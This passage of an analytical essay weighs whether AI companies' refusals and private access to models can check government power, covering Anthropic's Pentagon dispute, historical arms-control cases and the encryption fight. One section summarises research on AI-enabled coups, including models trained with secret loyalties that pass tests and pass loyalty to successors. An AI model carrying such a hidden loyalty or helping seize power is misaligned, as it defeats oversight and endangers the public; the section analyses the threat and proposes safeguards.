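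As a result, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, but contractors may use Claude elsewhere. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

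The majority's reasoning relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and might train in more. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that if the mere ability to manipulate a product is enough, the government could use the law against many disfavoured contractors. Any developer that trains its models to refuse certain military orders would be an obvious target.

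### What the refusal achieved

The Pentagon never had to do without AI. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that officials expected in September to move the last classified work off Claude by October. A spokesperson then told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

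Replacing Claude took about eight months, during which the Pentagon could still use it. In that time, Anthropic's refusal did not stop any known operation. There is no public evidence about whether officials later used another model for the two things Anthropic had refused.

Refusal is a weak check on a government with several suppliers, because the government needs only one of them to agree. Suppose each of four suppliers has a 90 per cent chance of refusing an abusive request, independently of the others. All four would refuse about 66 per cent of the time, so the government would find a willing supplier in roughly one case out of three. With eight suppliers, it would succeed more than half the time. Altman and Brockman argue that competition prevents a concentration of power, but competition also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that refuses.

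Mythos was harder to replace. The NSA and NASA reportedly began using it in April, weeks after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software flaws. In an October brief, 17 former national security officials cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a reason to reconsider the ban, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

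It isn't clear whether the NSA still uses the model. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June, and since the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, the spokesperson's October statement should apply to it too. But when CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said only that the Pentagon didn't use Claude for "war activities", supply-chain work or the things Anthropic refused to do, which doesn't rule out other uses.

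The case of Mythos suggests that a company has more bargaining power when it offers something that others can't. Anthropic never withheld Mythos from the government, so the case doesn't show what would happen if such a company refused. Anthropic briefed officials before the launch, gave agencies access, and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. At least in cyber operations, its most powerful model did more to supply the government with capability than to limit it.

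Anthropic's critics argue that a company should not have this kind of power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty for the military by keeping control over lawful uses. Another objection is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Amodei had offered to help it do, but poor reasons to ban every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic.

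The refusal did produce a public record of what the Pentagon had asked for, a ruling against retaliation and perhaps better terms in OpenAI's contract. These results depended on judges, journalists and a company rich enough to risk losing billions. A start-up with one large government customer might have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

This is a single case, during a war, under an administration unusually hostile to the company, and the litigation isn't over. It is some evidence about one supplier's refusal in a competitive market, but not about how a government would respond if all its suppliers refused together, or if citizens had models as strong as its own.

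### When a ruler needs fewer people

A president who wants to cancel an election depends on other people, as Locke's ruler did. He needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to keep the ministries running. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could do this work and so remove one of the oldest protections against tyranny. They identify three ways a small group might use AI to seize power.

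The most visible way is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. If the armed forces build robots and drones that obey whoever heads the chain of command, a head of state could order them to stay loyal after he breaks the law. No officer would have to persuade conscripts to fire on a crowd. The two uses Anthropic refused relate to this danger because autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and AI surveillance could replace many of the analysts and informers a police state needs.

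AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A company executive, an official or a foreign spy could train a model to behave normally in tests while serving one person's interests. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and armed forces that bought the successors would be deploying systems that served that person. Davidson and colleagues note that a plotter would not need to control the whole military, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces failed to intervene.

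The remaining route is exclusive access to very capable AI. A group that controlled the best models could run huge numbers of copies to plan a coup, break into computer systems, design weapons or manipulate opponents. The copies could do the work of a large expert staff without the group having to tell anyone else about the plan. This danger is the closest to the critics' worry about access lists like the one for Mythos.

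*AI-Enabled Coups* is a forecast about systems more capable than today's. Robots cannot yet occupy a capital, and a government that depended on AI would still need people to maintain power stations, data centres and weapons. Other groups with similar AI might also resist. But a would-be dictator does not need to replace everyone, because he gains each time AI takes over a job whose holder might have refused his orders.

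Relying on private companies to check a government also carries a risk, because the leaders of a leading AI company would be well placed to plant a secret loyalty in its models or keep the best ones for themselves. Michael warned of the same danger, hidden biases and backdoors, in his official case against Anthropic. The evidence did not support that charge against Anthropic, but the general worry is reasonable and applies equally to the companies that replaced it. Checking every supplier's models would address it better than excluding one supplier.

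### Spreading the capability

Wide access, in which companies let the public use their best models as a service, would help people find flaws in their own systems and examine what officials publish. However, a company can end this access at any time, and a government can order it to, as the June export controls showed. Wide access also helps criminals. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend narrower access, in which several independent institutions have powerful capabilities so that no small group has them alone. These institutions could include Congress, the courts and outside auditors. An access list that included them would have served the public better than one that included the NSA but none of the bodies that oversee it.

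Open-weight models are much harder to take away, but they trail the frontier. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that they trailed by about three months on average. In late September 2026 the best open-weight model scored 46.3 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to the model's developer, Xiaomi. The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Index points do not convert neatly into months, but the gap was clearly not trivial.

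Even if open models did not lag behind the most advanced ones, citizens would not be equal to the state. Someone with one server can run a few copies of a model, while an agency with a data centre can run thousands and combine them with secret intelligence. The agency can also remove any safeguards. Open publication helps the public defend against some attacks, such as those that exploit flaws an ordinary programmer could repair, but it does little against surveillance by a government that already has the data.

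The Pentagon itself likes open models. Michael said he preferred American ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, although none had yet reached the frontier. Open models appeal to a military buyer because their developers can't withdraw them and would struggle to enforce conditions on their use. Better open models would therefore strengthen one check on government, by giving citizens a tool that officials can't easily take away, but weaken another, the power of companies to refuse, which Anthropic tried to use.

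Dividing control is a more direct response to coups. Davidson and colleagues want armed forces to buy AI systems from several suppliers, and they want no single person to command enough of them to seize power. Using several suppliers makes it less likely that someone could control a whole army through one hidden loyalty, but it also lets a government more easily find a supplier who will agree to anything, as in the calculation above. Requiring more than one party to agree keeps the benefit without this drawback. For instance, a large surveillance operation might need approval from a judge as well as the agency, and an armed system might need authorisation from two separate commands.

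All of this gets harder if the government builds its own frontier AI in one central project. *AI-Enabled Coups* advises governments to avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to make any such project coup-resistant. Going by its other proposals, developers would train the models to refuse to help with a coup and test them for secret loyalties. The project would have strong security against theft and tampering, and would disclose to overseers what its models can do and how it uses its computing power. Congress would have its own technical experts, so that it would not have to rely on the president's staff to explain the project.

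These safeguards depend on the independence of the people who run them. In a single night in January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. Overseers of a central AI project would need more job security than the inspectors general had, and ideally a duty to report to Congress and the courts. Rules that require a model to obey the law are useful, but they would not have settled the Pentagon dispute, because the government asked for lawful uses and Anthropic thought the law allowed too much.

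### Whether people have to match the state's force

Some arguments for keeping AI in private hands assume that citizens restrain a government by having comparable force, like Locke's 100,000 men, who could at least fight back. The best-known evidence on this comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and nonviolent resistance. They expanded it into a book in 2011.

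They collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory, and classified each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full stated aim within a limited time and clearly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Nonviolence had no advantage in struggles for secession, where almost all campaigns failed.

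Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to participation. Many more people can join a strike or a boycott than an armed group, including the old and the cautious. Soldiers and officials are more reluctant to obey orders against a large and varied crowd because it is likely to include their relatives and neighbours. Businesses may also withdraw their support. On this account, governments give way because the people they depend on stop cooperating, which can happen even when the government is far better armed than its opponents.

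The comparison may make nonviolence look more effective than it is, because people may choose nonviolence where a government is already vulnerable and take up arms where peaceful protest is hopeless. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for this, but statistical adjustment cannot fully replace an experiment. Small nonviolent movements that the police crush at the start may also leave few records, so the data probably miss some failures.

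Later researchers have questioned how movements are categorised as violent or nonviolent. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, pointed out that many movements classed as nonviolent included riots and attacks on police. They studied 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation. Alexei Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, added campaigns he thought the original data had missed, treated unarmed violence as a separate category, and disputed that strict nonviolence had an advantage.

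These criticisms count more against the claim that protesters should never throw stones than against the claim that they need not match the state's force. A crowd with stones and petrol bombs still has far less force than an army. If such crowds sometimes win, it is probably for much the same reason as peaceful ones, which is that soldiers and officials become unwilling to do what is needed to stop them.

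Protest has been working less well, which is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on it. Chenoweth later found that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s. Fewer than one in ten violent campaigns succeeded in that decade, so the decline is not an argument for arming the public. Governments may have learned to respond more cleverly, and digital surveillance may have helped them.

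The data also provide little evidence about deterrence, because if a government never attempts a crackdown for fear of an armed or technically capable public, there is no campaign to count. Private AI might deter crackdowns in this way without anyone noticing. It could also help unarmed movements to organise, translate and keep their communications secure.

Above all, none of the governments in the data had machines that could replace their soldiers. The nearest parallel may be a ruler whose forces have few ties to the population. In Bahrain in 2011, a very large share of the population joined protests against the monarchy, but the uprising failed. The monarchy relied on police recruited partly from abroad and on troops from Saudi Arabia. An army of obedient machines would have even fewer ties to the protesters, so the historical success rates might not apply at all.

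If governments depend on people's cooperation, a law that keeps people in positions where they can refuse an order protects the public more directly than giving everyone a powerful model does. Such a law would, for example, forbid autonomous weapons in domestic policing and require human officers to approve arrests and surveillance. It would be easier to enforce before machines had replaced the officers.

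## What earlier cases of giving up capability show

Governments and scientists have given up dangerous capabilities before, and both sides of the AI debate cite the results. Each case raises four questions: who gave up what, who was not bound, who gained, and what would probably have happened otherwise. Answering the last question takes some guesswork, but it is the only way to judge whether the restraint made a difference.

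### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. His decision, recorded in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), covered both lethal and incapacitating agents and allowed only defensive research, such as immunisation. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

In the same memorandum, Nixon kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if deterrence failed. He was therefore selective about what he gave up unilaterally. American officials saw little military use for biological weapons, and the United States, with thousands of nuclear warheads, did not need them to deter a biological attack.

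Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. American and Soviet negotiators removed the draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The resulting Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited governments from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons but provided no means of checking compliance.

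At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. It grew to 40 or 50 research and production sites, and some of the plants could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. About 65,000 people worked in it, according to a review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history. The convention legally bound the Soviet Union but did not restrain it in practice. A defector exposed the programme in 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it only in 1992. Talks about access to the military laboratories broke down in 1996, and three laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

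Critics of a one-sided AI pause have used this history since at least 2023, when R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* cited the Soviet breach and argued that good actors will need AI to block bad ones. The breach is beyond dispute, but it is less clear that American restraint caused the Soviet expansion or that the expansion made the Soviet Union more powerful.

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, so it did not depend on the United States giving up its own. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that by the late 1960s some defence officials thought the programme was ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with growing nuclear forces. He thinks the American decision to give up biological weapons may have strengthened their case. They lost the argument to Yuri Ovchinnikov,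 an influential scientist who promoted genetic engineering, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme. Zilinskas believes Smirnov probably told his colleagues that the Americans had lied and moved the work into companies and universities. The records are still secret, so this account is a reconstruction.

American agencies may have helped Smirnov make that argument. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about weapons research since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent passed on the claim that the United States was secretly continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of the year. The 2012 history suggested that it may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two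 years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be right, since the deception might have changed how much anthrax the Soviet Union made without affecting that decision.

Nixon's restraint was public and genuine, but Soviet officers could doubt it because they had no way to check. If Zilinskas is right about Smirnov, that doubt helped the people who wanted to expand the Soviet program. The case supports demanding verification at least as much as it supports keeping the weapons.

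The military gain appears to have been small. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them, but Leitenberg found only air-dropped bomblets and spray systems for medium bombers, neither of which could reach the continental United States. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. Carus (2014), in a review of the 2012 history, finds it hard to believe that such a huge programme had such limited military capabilities, and warns that outsiders know almost nothing about how the Soviet Union meant to use the weapons. Scientists who worked on the weapons told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they might have been for the survivors of a nuclear war, or for use against China, but none of them had high enough clearance to know.

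Even if the weapons were better than the evidence suggests, the Soviet government could not threaten anyone with them, because it had to keep them secret. The best-documented victims were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Secrecy would limit an AI programme much less, because a government can hack or spy with a hidden model every day and gains more if nobody knows about it.

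If the United States had kept its biological weapons, the Soviet programme would probably have continued anyway, and the Americans would have had a second way to retaliate, which they hardly needed. Keeping the weapons might also have given the Soviet Union more to copy, since Leitenberg notes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme. Nixon's decision did little to weaken his country's security because it had another means of deterrence, but a country that stopped developing AI might not have a substitute.

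### Chemical weapons

Governments took much longer to give up chemical weapons, but they did it together and with inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them while international inspectors watch. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both of them years after the original deadline.

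The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for surprise inspections are also stronger than those in MIRI's draft AI treaty, under which the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Any member of the convention can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within twelve hours. However, no government requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and a right to inspect deters little if everyone expects it to go unused. Governments may have feared revealing their intelligence, or accusing a country and finding nothing.

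Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cheated. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the convention's organisation later found that the Syrian air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. Britain blamed Russia for the nerve agent that poisoned a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, a year after Russia had officially destroyed its last stock. Inspectors had confirmed that each country destroyed the weapons it declared, but not that it had no others.

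Still, it is hard to name a country that became more powerful because others had given up chemical weapons. Syria's attacks killed and terrified civilians, but Syria had used these weapons before it joined the convention, and probably would have kept its whole arsenal if it hadn't joined. The American and Russian arsenals might have shrunk even without the convention. Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of the American stock in 1985, and old nerve-agent shells are expensive and dangerous to keep. The inspections probably mattered most because they reassured each country that the other had finished destroying its weapons.

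### The treaty that exempts the strong

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest historical case to the critics' complaint. It allowed the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. Every other member had to promise never to acquire any and to admit inspectors to its civilian nuclear sites. In exchange, those members received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that all parties would "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

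The Washington Free Beacon's recent *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which criticizes AI treaties, argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a poor record. It counts five nuclear states when the treaty was ratified and four more since. It credits American power, rather than the treaty, with preventing further spread, saying that most American allies stopped short of building weapons because they believed the United States would defend them.

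Nine states have nuclear weapons today, four more than the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but one of those four, Israel, probably had a usable weapon by 1967, before the treaty existed. India and Pakistan never joined. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991. North Korea is the only country that joined, left and then tested a weapon. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four additions in half a century is a good result by that standard, but Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, and nobody can test what would have happened without the treaty.

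The Washington Free Beacon is probably right that American guarantees were much of the reason allied countries such as South Korea and Japan did not build nuclear weapons. But a guarantee and the Non-Proliferation Treaty can reinforce each other. A country that trusts its protector may still want to know that its neighbours are not building a bomb, and inspectors can check. Sweden, which had no American guarantee, also gave up a weapons programme in the 1960s and joined the treaty.

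Inspections had a serious gap at first. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to buildings they had been visiting. They had missed it because they were checking the material that Iraq declared. From 1997, an additional agreement gave inspectors wider access, but only in countries whose governments chose to sign it.

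Critics complain that the five exempt states have kept their side of the Article VI bargain badly. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000 in 2025, but this reduction came mainly from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the remaining warheads could still destroy most large cities. China has been adding to its arsenal. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that governments must both negotiate nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but nobody could compel them to do so. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear state has joined it.

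Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of Soviet nuclear disarmament, calls the non-proliferation system essentially discriminatory in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today, 2022). The system lets Russia keep nuclear weapons, and since 2022 Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage other governments from helping Ukraine. Yet many of the states that gave up the option of nuclear weapons would probably be no safer if they and all their neighbours had kept it. Sweden, for example, benefits more from forgoing nuclear weapons if Finland and Poland forgo them too, even though Russia does not.

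The treaty is evidence that an unequal arrangement can limit a danger and last for decades. It also suggests that a vague promise will not make the exempt parties give up their exemption. Article VI had no deadline, numbers or penalty. If an AI law binds companies now and leaves limits on the government for later, it should set a date for those limits and specify what happens if the government misses it.

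### Ukraine and the warheads on its soil

Critics of disarmament cite Ukraine more often than any other country. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. American aid later helped Ukraine dismantle 176 missile complexes and 44 strategic bombers and send some 2,000 strategic warheads to Russia, according to the Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

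People still disagree about what Ukraine gave up, and the answer depends on whether control of a nuclear weapon means owning it, guarding it or being able to fire it, which were separate in Ukraine. In March 2025 Richard Grenell, an envoy of President Trump, wrote that the weapons had never been Ukraine's. Meduza's *Trump envoy claims nukes Ukraine gave up under Budapest Memorandum were ‘Russia’s’* (2025) reports that Steven Pifer, who had helped negotiate the 1994 agreement, answered that they were ex-Soviet, not Russian, and that Ukraine alone had custody of the warheads in storage.

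Moscow had the ability to fire the Soviet nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Budjeryn (2022) explains that President Yeltsin and the commander of the joint post-Soviet forces held launch authority, and that the command system ran through long underground cables to Moscow. Ownership of the weapons was never settled. When the successor states and the United States met in Lisbon in May 1992 to sort out the Soviet Union's arms treaties, Russia declared that Ukraine was already a non-nuclear state. Ukraine replied that, as a legal successor of the Soviet Union, it had a right to the weapons and was giving them up voluntarily.

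Custody of the warheads shifted towards Ukraine. In April 1992 Ukraine absorbed the strategic units on its territory into its own army, according to Russia in Global Affairs. By mid-1993 many missile troops there, including some who physically guarded warheads, had taken Ukrainian military oaths.

Ukraine could probably have gained control of the nuclear weapons in its custody. At the time, Russian officers told *Time* magazine that Ukraine would need six months to a year to break the launch codes. Western analysts estimated 12 to 18 months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023). The Russian officers had a reason to make the danger sound imminent, but others took it seriously too. James Woolsey, who became director of the CIA soon afterwards, wrote in a memo that Ukraine's military industry could support a nuclear-armed state, according to The National Interest's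 *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*.

The weapons might still not have deterred Russia. Budjeryn told Arms Control Today that the intercontinental missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more and so could not credibly threaten much of Russia beyond perhaps Vladivostok. Her point is weaker for the bombers. According to the Russian officers, Ukraine was most interested in the bombers' roughly 500 cruise missiles and gravity bombs. But Ukraine could not make new warheads or the fuel for them, and would have had to build that industry while its economy was collapsing.

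Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. In return, it received reactor fuel to compensate for the uranium in its warheads and, in December 1994, the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these promises. The agreement's text, *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), does not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Ukrainian negotiators had pushed for legally binding guarantees, but the Americans refused to take on a new commitment.

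Russia broke the first two promises in 2014. The United States and Britain took the matter to the Security Council, where Russia vetoed the resolution. The two countries also called the consultations that the memorandum provides for. These were held in Paris, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, did not attend even though he was in the city. The party most likely to break the agreement could block one remedy and ignore the other.

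This fits the critics' argument well. A weaker party gave up its capability to a powerful actor that kept its own, and the powerful actor later attacked. Many Ukrainians had expected this. In a 1993 poll that Euromaidan Press cites, 45 per cent wanted nuclear status and 35 per cent preferred disarmament.

The argument is weaker on what would have happened if Ukraine had kept the weapons. According to the Belfer Center report, which draws on a conference of negotiators and scholars, Ukraine would have risked losing International Monetary Fund loans, being isolated from Europe, and facing Russian sabotage or attack while the weapons were still unusable. In the report's assessment, it is very possible that Ukraine would not be an independent country today. Many of the participants had worked on the policy they were defending, so their account may be somewhat biased. But Ukraine would have been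 in danger between announcing a nuclear programme and having a working deterrent, and it was poor and dependent on Russian oil and gas.

Budjeryn thinks Ukraine was right to disarm and that the West later downplayed the promises it had made. Her view seems the most plausible, but it leaves a problem Ukraine could not solve. The warheads were all gone by 1996 and Ukraine could not get them back, while Russia could break its promises at any time afterwards. A party in that position should give up its capability in stages, as the other side delivers, and keep what it can until the end. An AI company that hands its models and staff to a government project is closer to Ukraine's position than one that pauses training for six months and can then resume.

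### A government key to private messages

Ukraine gave up a capability to another state. In the 1990s dispute over encryption, the American government asked its own citizens to accept weaker privacy while keeping stronger protection for itself.

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls using a secret method. The government would split a copy of each chip's unique key between two agencies, and police with legal authority to tap a phone could get both halves and listen. Nobody had to buy the chip, but the government planned to make it the standard through its own purchases, and it kept export controls on strong encryption for which it held no keys.

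Civil liberties groups, cryptographers and technology companies all opposed the plan. About 50,000 people signed an electronic petition, a large number for 1994. Companies also had a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers did not want telephones that the US government could unlock. Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. The chip sent a short block of data that let police identify the right key, and it checked that block with a code of only 16 bits. There are 65,536 such codes, and Blaze calculated that it would take about 42 minutes on average to find a false block that passed the check.

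The government bought several thousand of the telephones, but hardly anyone else did. The plan had failed by 1996. That year, prosecutors ended a three-year investigation of Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet. In 2000 the government removed most of its export restrictions on consumer encryption. Strong encryption without a government key now protects ordinary messages and online payments.

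Encryption is the best example for people who want capability in private hands. Citizens refused to give it up, and they still have a protection that officials would have weakened. The downside is that criminals use the same encryption to hide evidence, as police have repeatedly complained. The disaster that officials warned of has not happened, but it is hard to count the crimes that went unsolved because of encryption.

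The government also found other ways to get access. In October 1994, during the Clipper dispute, Congress required telephone companies to build their networks so that police could tap them. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was spending around $250 million a year on a programme to weaken commercial security products. In 2024 Chinese hackers reportedly got into the systems that American companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. Rivals can thus exploit access created for a government, which supports the critics' case, though they seldom make this point about AI.

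Encryption differs from a frontier model in ways that make the success hard to repeat. It is mostly defensive, since it can hide a message but can't break into a hospital's computers. It also runs on any cheap computer, and a good programmer can write it from published mathematics, so people could make more when a state tried to restrict it. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and in June 2026 a single export-control letter made Anthropic switch off two such models for everyone. Open-weight models are more like PGP, though someone still has to pay to train them.

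### The physicists who stopped publishing

In 1940 a group of scientists chose to withhold a dangerous capability from the public, which is closer to what Anthropic did with Mythos than any arms treaty is. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had been urging colleagues since early 1939 not to publish their work on nuclear fission, in case Germany used it to build a bomb. His first attempt failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to join. In April 1939 the group published its finding that a splitting uranium nucleus releases several neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. Within days, physicists in two German cities had written to their government about that possibility.

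By 1940 Germany was conquering western Europe, and it was easier to persuade physicists to keep their work secret. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, arranged for journals to send papers on fission to a committee that could hold them back, though no law required this. Physicists still got credit for their work, because the journals recorded when each paper had arrived and could publish it after the war. In one of the withheld papers, Louis Turner suggested that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that would be suitable for a bomb.

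Historians disagree about how much the silence harmed the German programme. The strongest claim is that it kept Germany from using graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured very pure graphite in New York in 1940 and found that it absorbed few neutrons. Szilard pressed Fermi, who disliked secrecy, not to publish. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and concluded in January 1941 that graphite would not work. The Germans relied instead on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which saboteurs and bombers later put out of action. On this account, if Bothe had read Fermi's figures, he would have suspected impurities, and Germany might have built a reactor much sooner.

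Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, disputes this. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had worked out that impurities were to blame. The German army knew that purer graphite might work, but thought it would cost too much and that heavy water was the better choice. In 1942 the army also decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. Even with the American papers, Germany would have lacked the money and factories the Manhattan Project had. Secrecy also did not keep the Germans from the idea of a new explosive element. In June 1940, before journals had tightened their limits on publication, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of neptunium, the element next to plutonium. A month later the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested to the German army that a reactor could produce an explosive.

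Walker's account of why Germany had no bomb in 1945 is more convincing. Even if he is right, the withheld papers may have slowed the Germans somewhat. The scientists who withheld them feared Hitler and could not know how badly his project would go, so even a small chance of slowing it justified delaying publication. They gave up little, since they could continue their research and share it with trusted colleagues.

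When researchers withhold a result, a rival can infer that it is worth having. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb. Anthropic revealed more in April 2026 by announcing what Mythos could do, though it had little choice if it wanted companies to repair their software.

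The physicists' own government gained far more than any rival lost. Szilard had also helped to draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb. The army took over the research in 1942 and made secrecy compulsory. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan before giving it a chance to surrender on public terms. The petition had no effect, and afterwards he had no say over the weapon. That is a sobering precedent for anyone who fears their own state, but the government gained its power mostly because the scientists decided to build the bomb for it. If they had published everything, the United States would probably have built it anyway.

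### Comparing the cases

| Case | Matching commitment | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | None | None | American stocks destroyed, Soviet programme expanded |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes, on paper | None | Soviet Union cheated until it dissolved in 1991 and the programme continued in Russia into 1992, with little known military gain |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Inspectors | Declared stocks destroyed, some members still used or hid weapons |
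| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states exempt | Inspectors, mainly for the rest | Nine nuclear states, disarmament incomplete |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Promises, no duty to defend | Removal checked, promises unenforceable | Russia broke them in 2014 |
| Clipper chip, 1993 | None from the government | Design secret | Plan failed, private encryption spread |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Allied scientists only | None | Effect on Germany disputed, US government gained the bomb |

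In these cases, governments complied better when there were inspections. But they may accept inspectors mainly when they no longer value a weapon much, which would mean that inspections explain only part of the better compliance. Governments accepted inspections of chemical weapons, which were unreliable on the battlefield, but the nuclear powers have never accepted comparable inspections of all their warheads. If frontier AI is as useful as its makers believe, governments will probably behave more as they have with nuclear weapons.

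The table's seven cases are also far too few to establish a rule, and people remember them because something dramatic happened. An inventor who quietly dropped a dangerous idea leaves no record, and neither does a government that cheated and was never caught. A list that included the ban on blinding laser weapons and the Antarctic Treaty would look more encouraging than one that included the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which Japan abandoned before the Second World War.

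Even a perfect sample of earlier cases would be a misleading guide to software, because a government that deletes an AI model can secretly keep a copy. Ukraine could not do that with the warheads it sent to Russia, which were heavy and radioactive. In this respect AI models are most like biological weapons, since germs can be regrown from a single vial. The Soviet Union, the largest signatory of the Biological Weapons Convention, violated it from the time it took effect until the country dissolved. The data centres that train frontier models are easier to find than the Soviet laboratories were, so the history gives more reason to hope for limits on training new models than for the surrender of finished ones.
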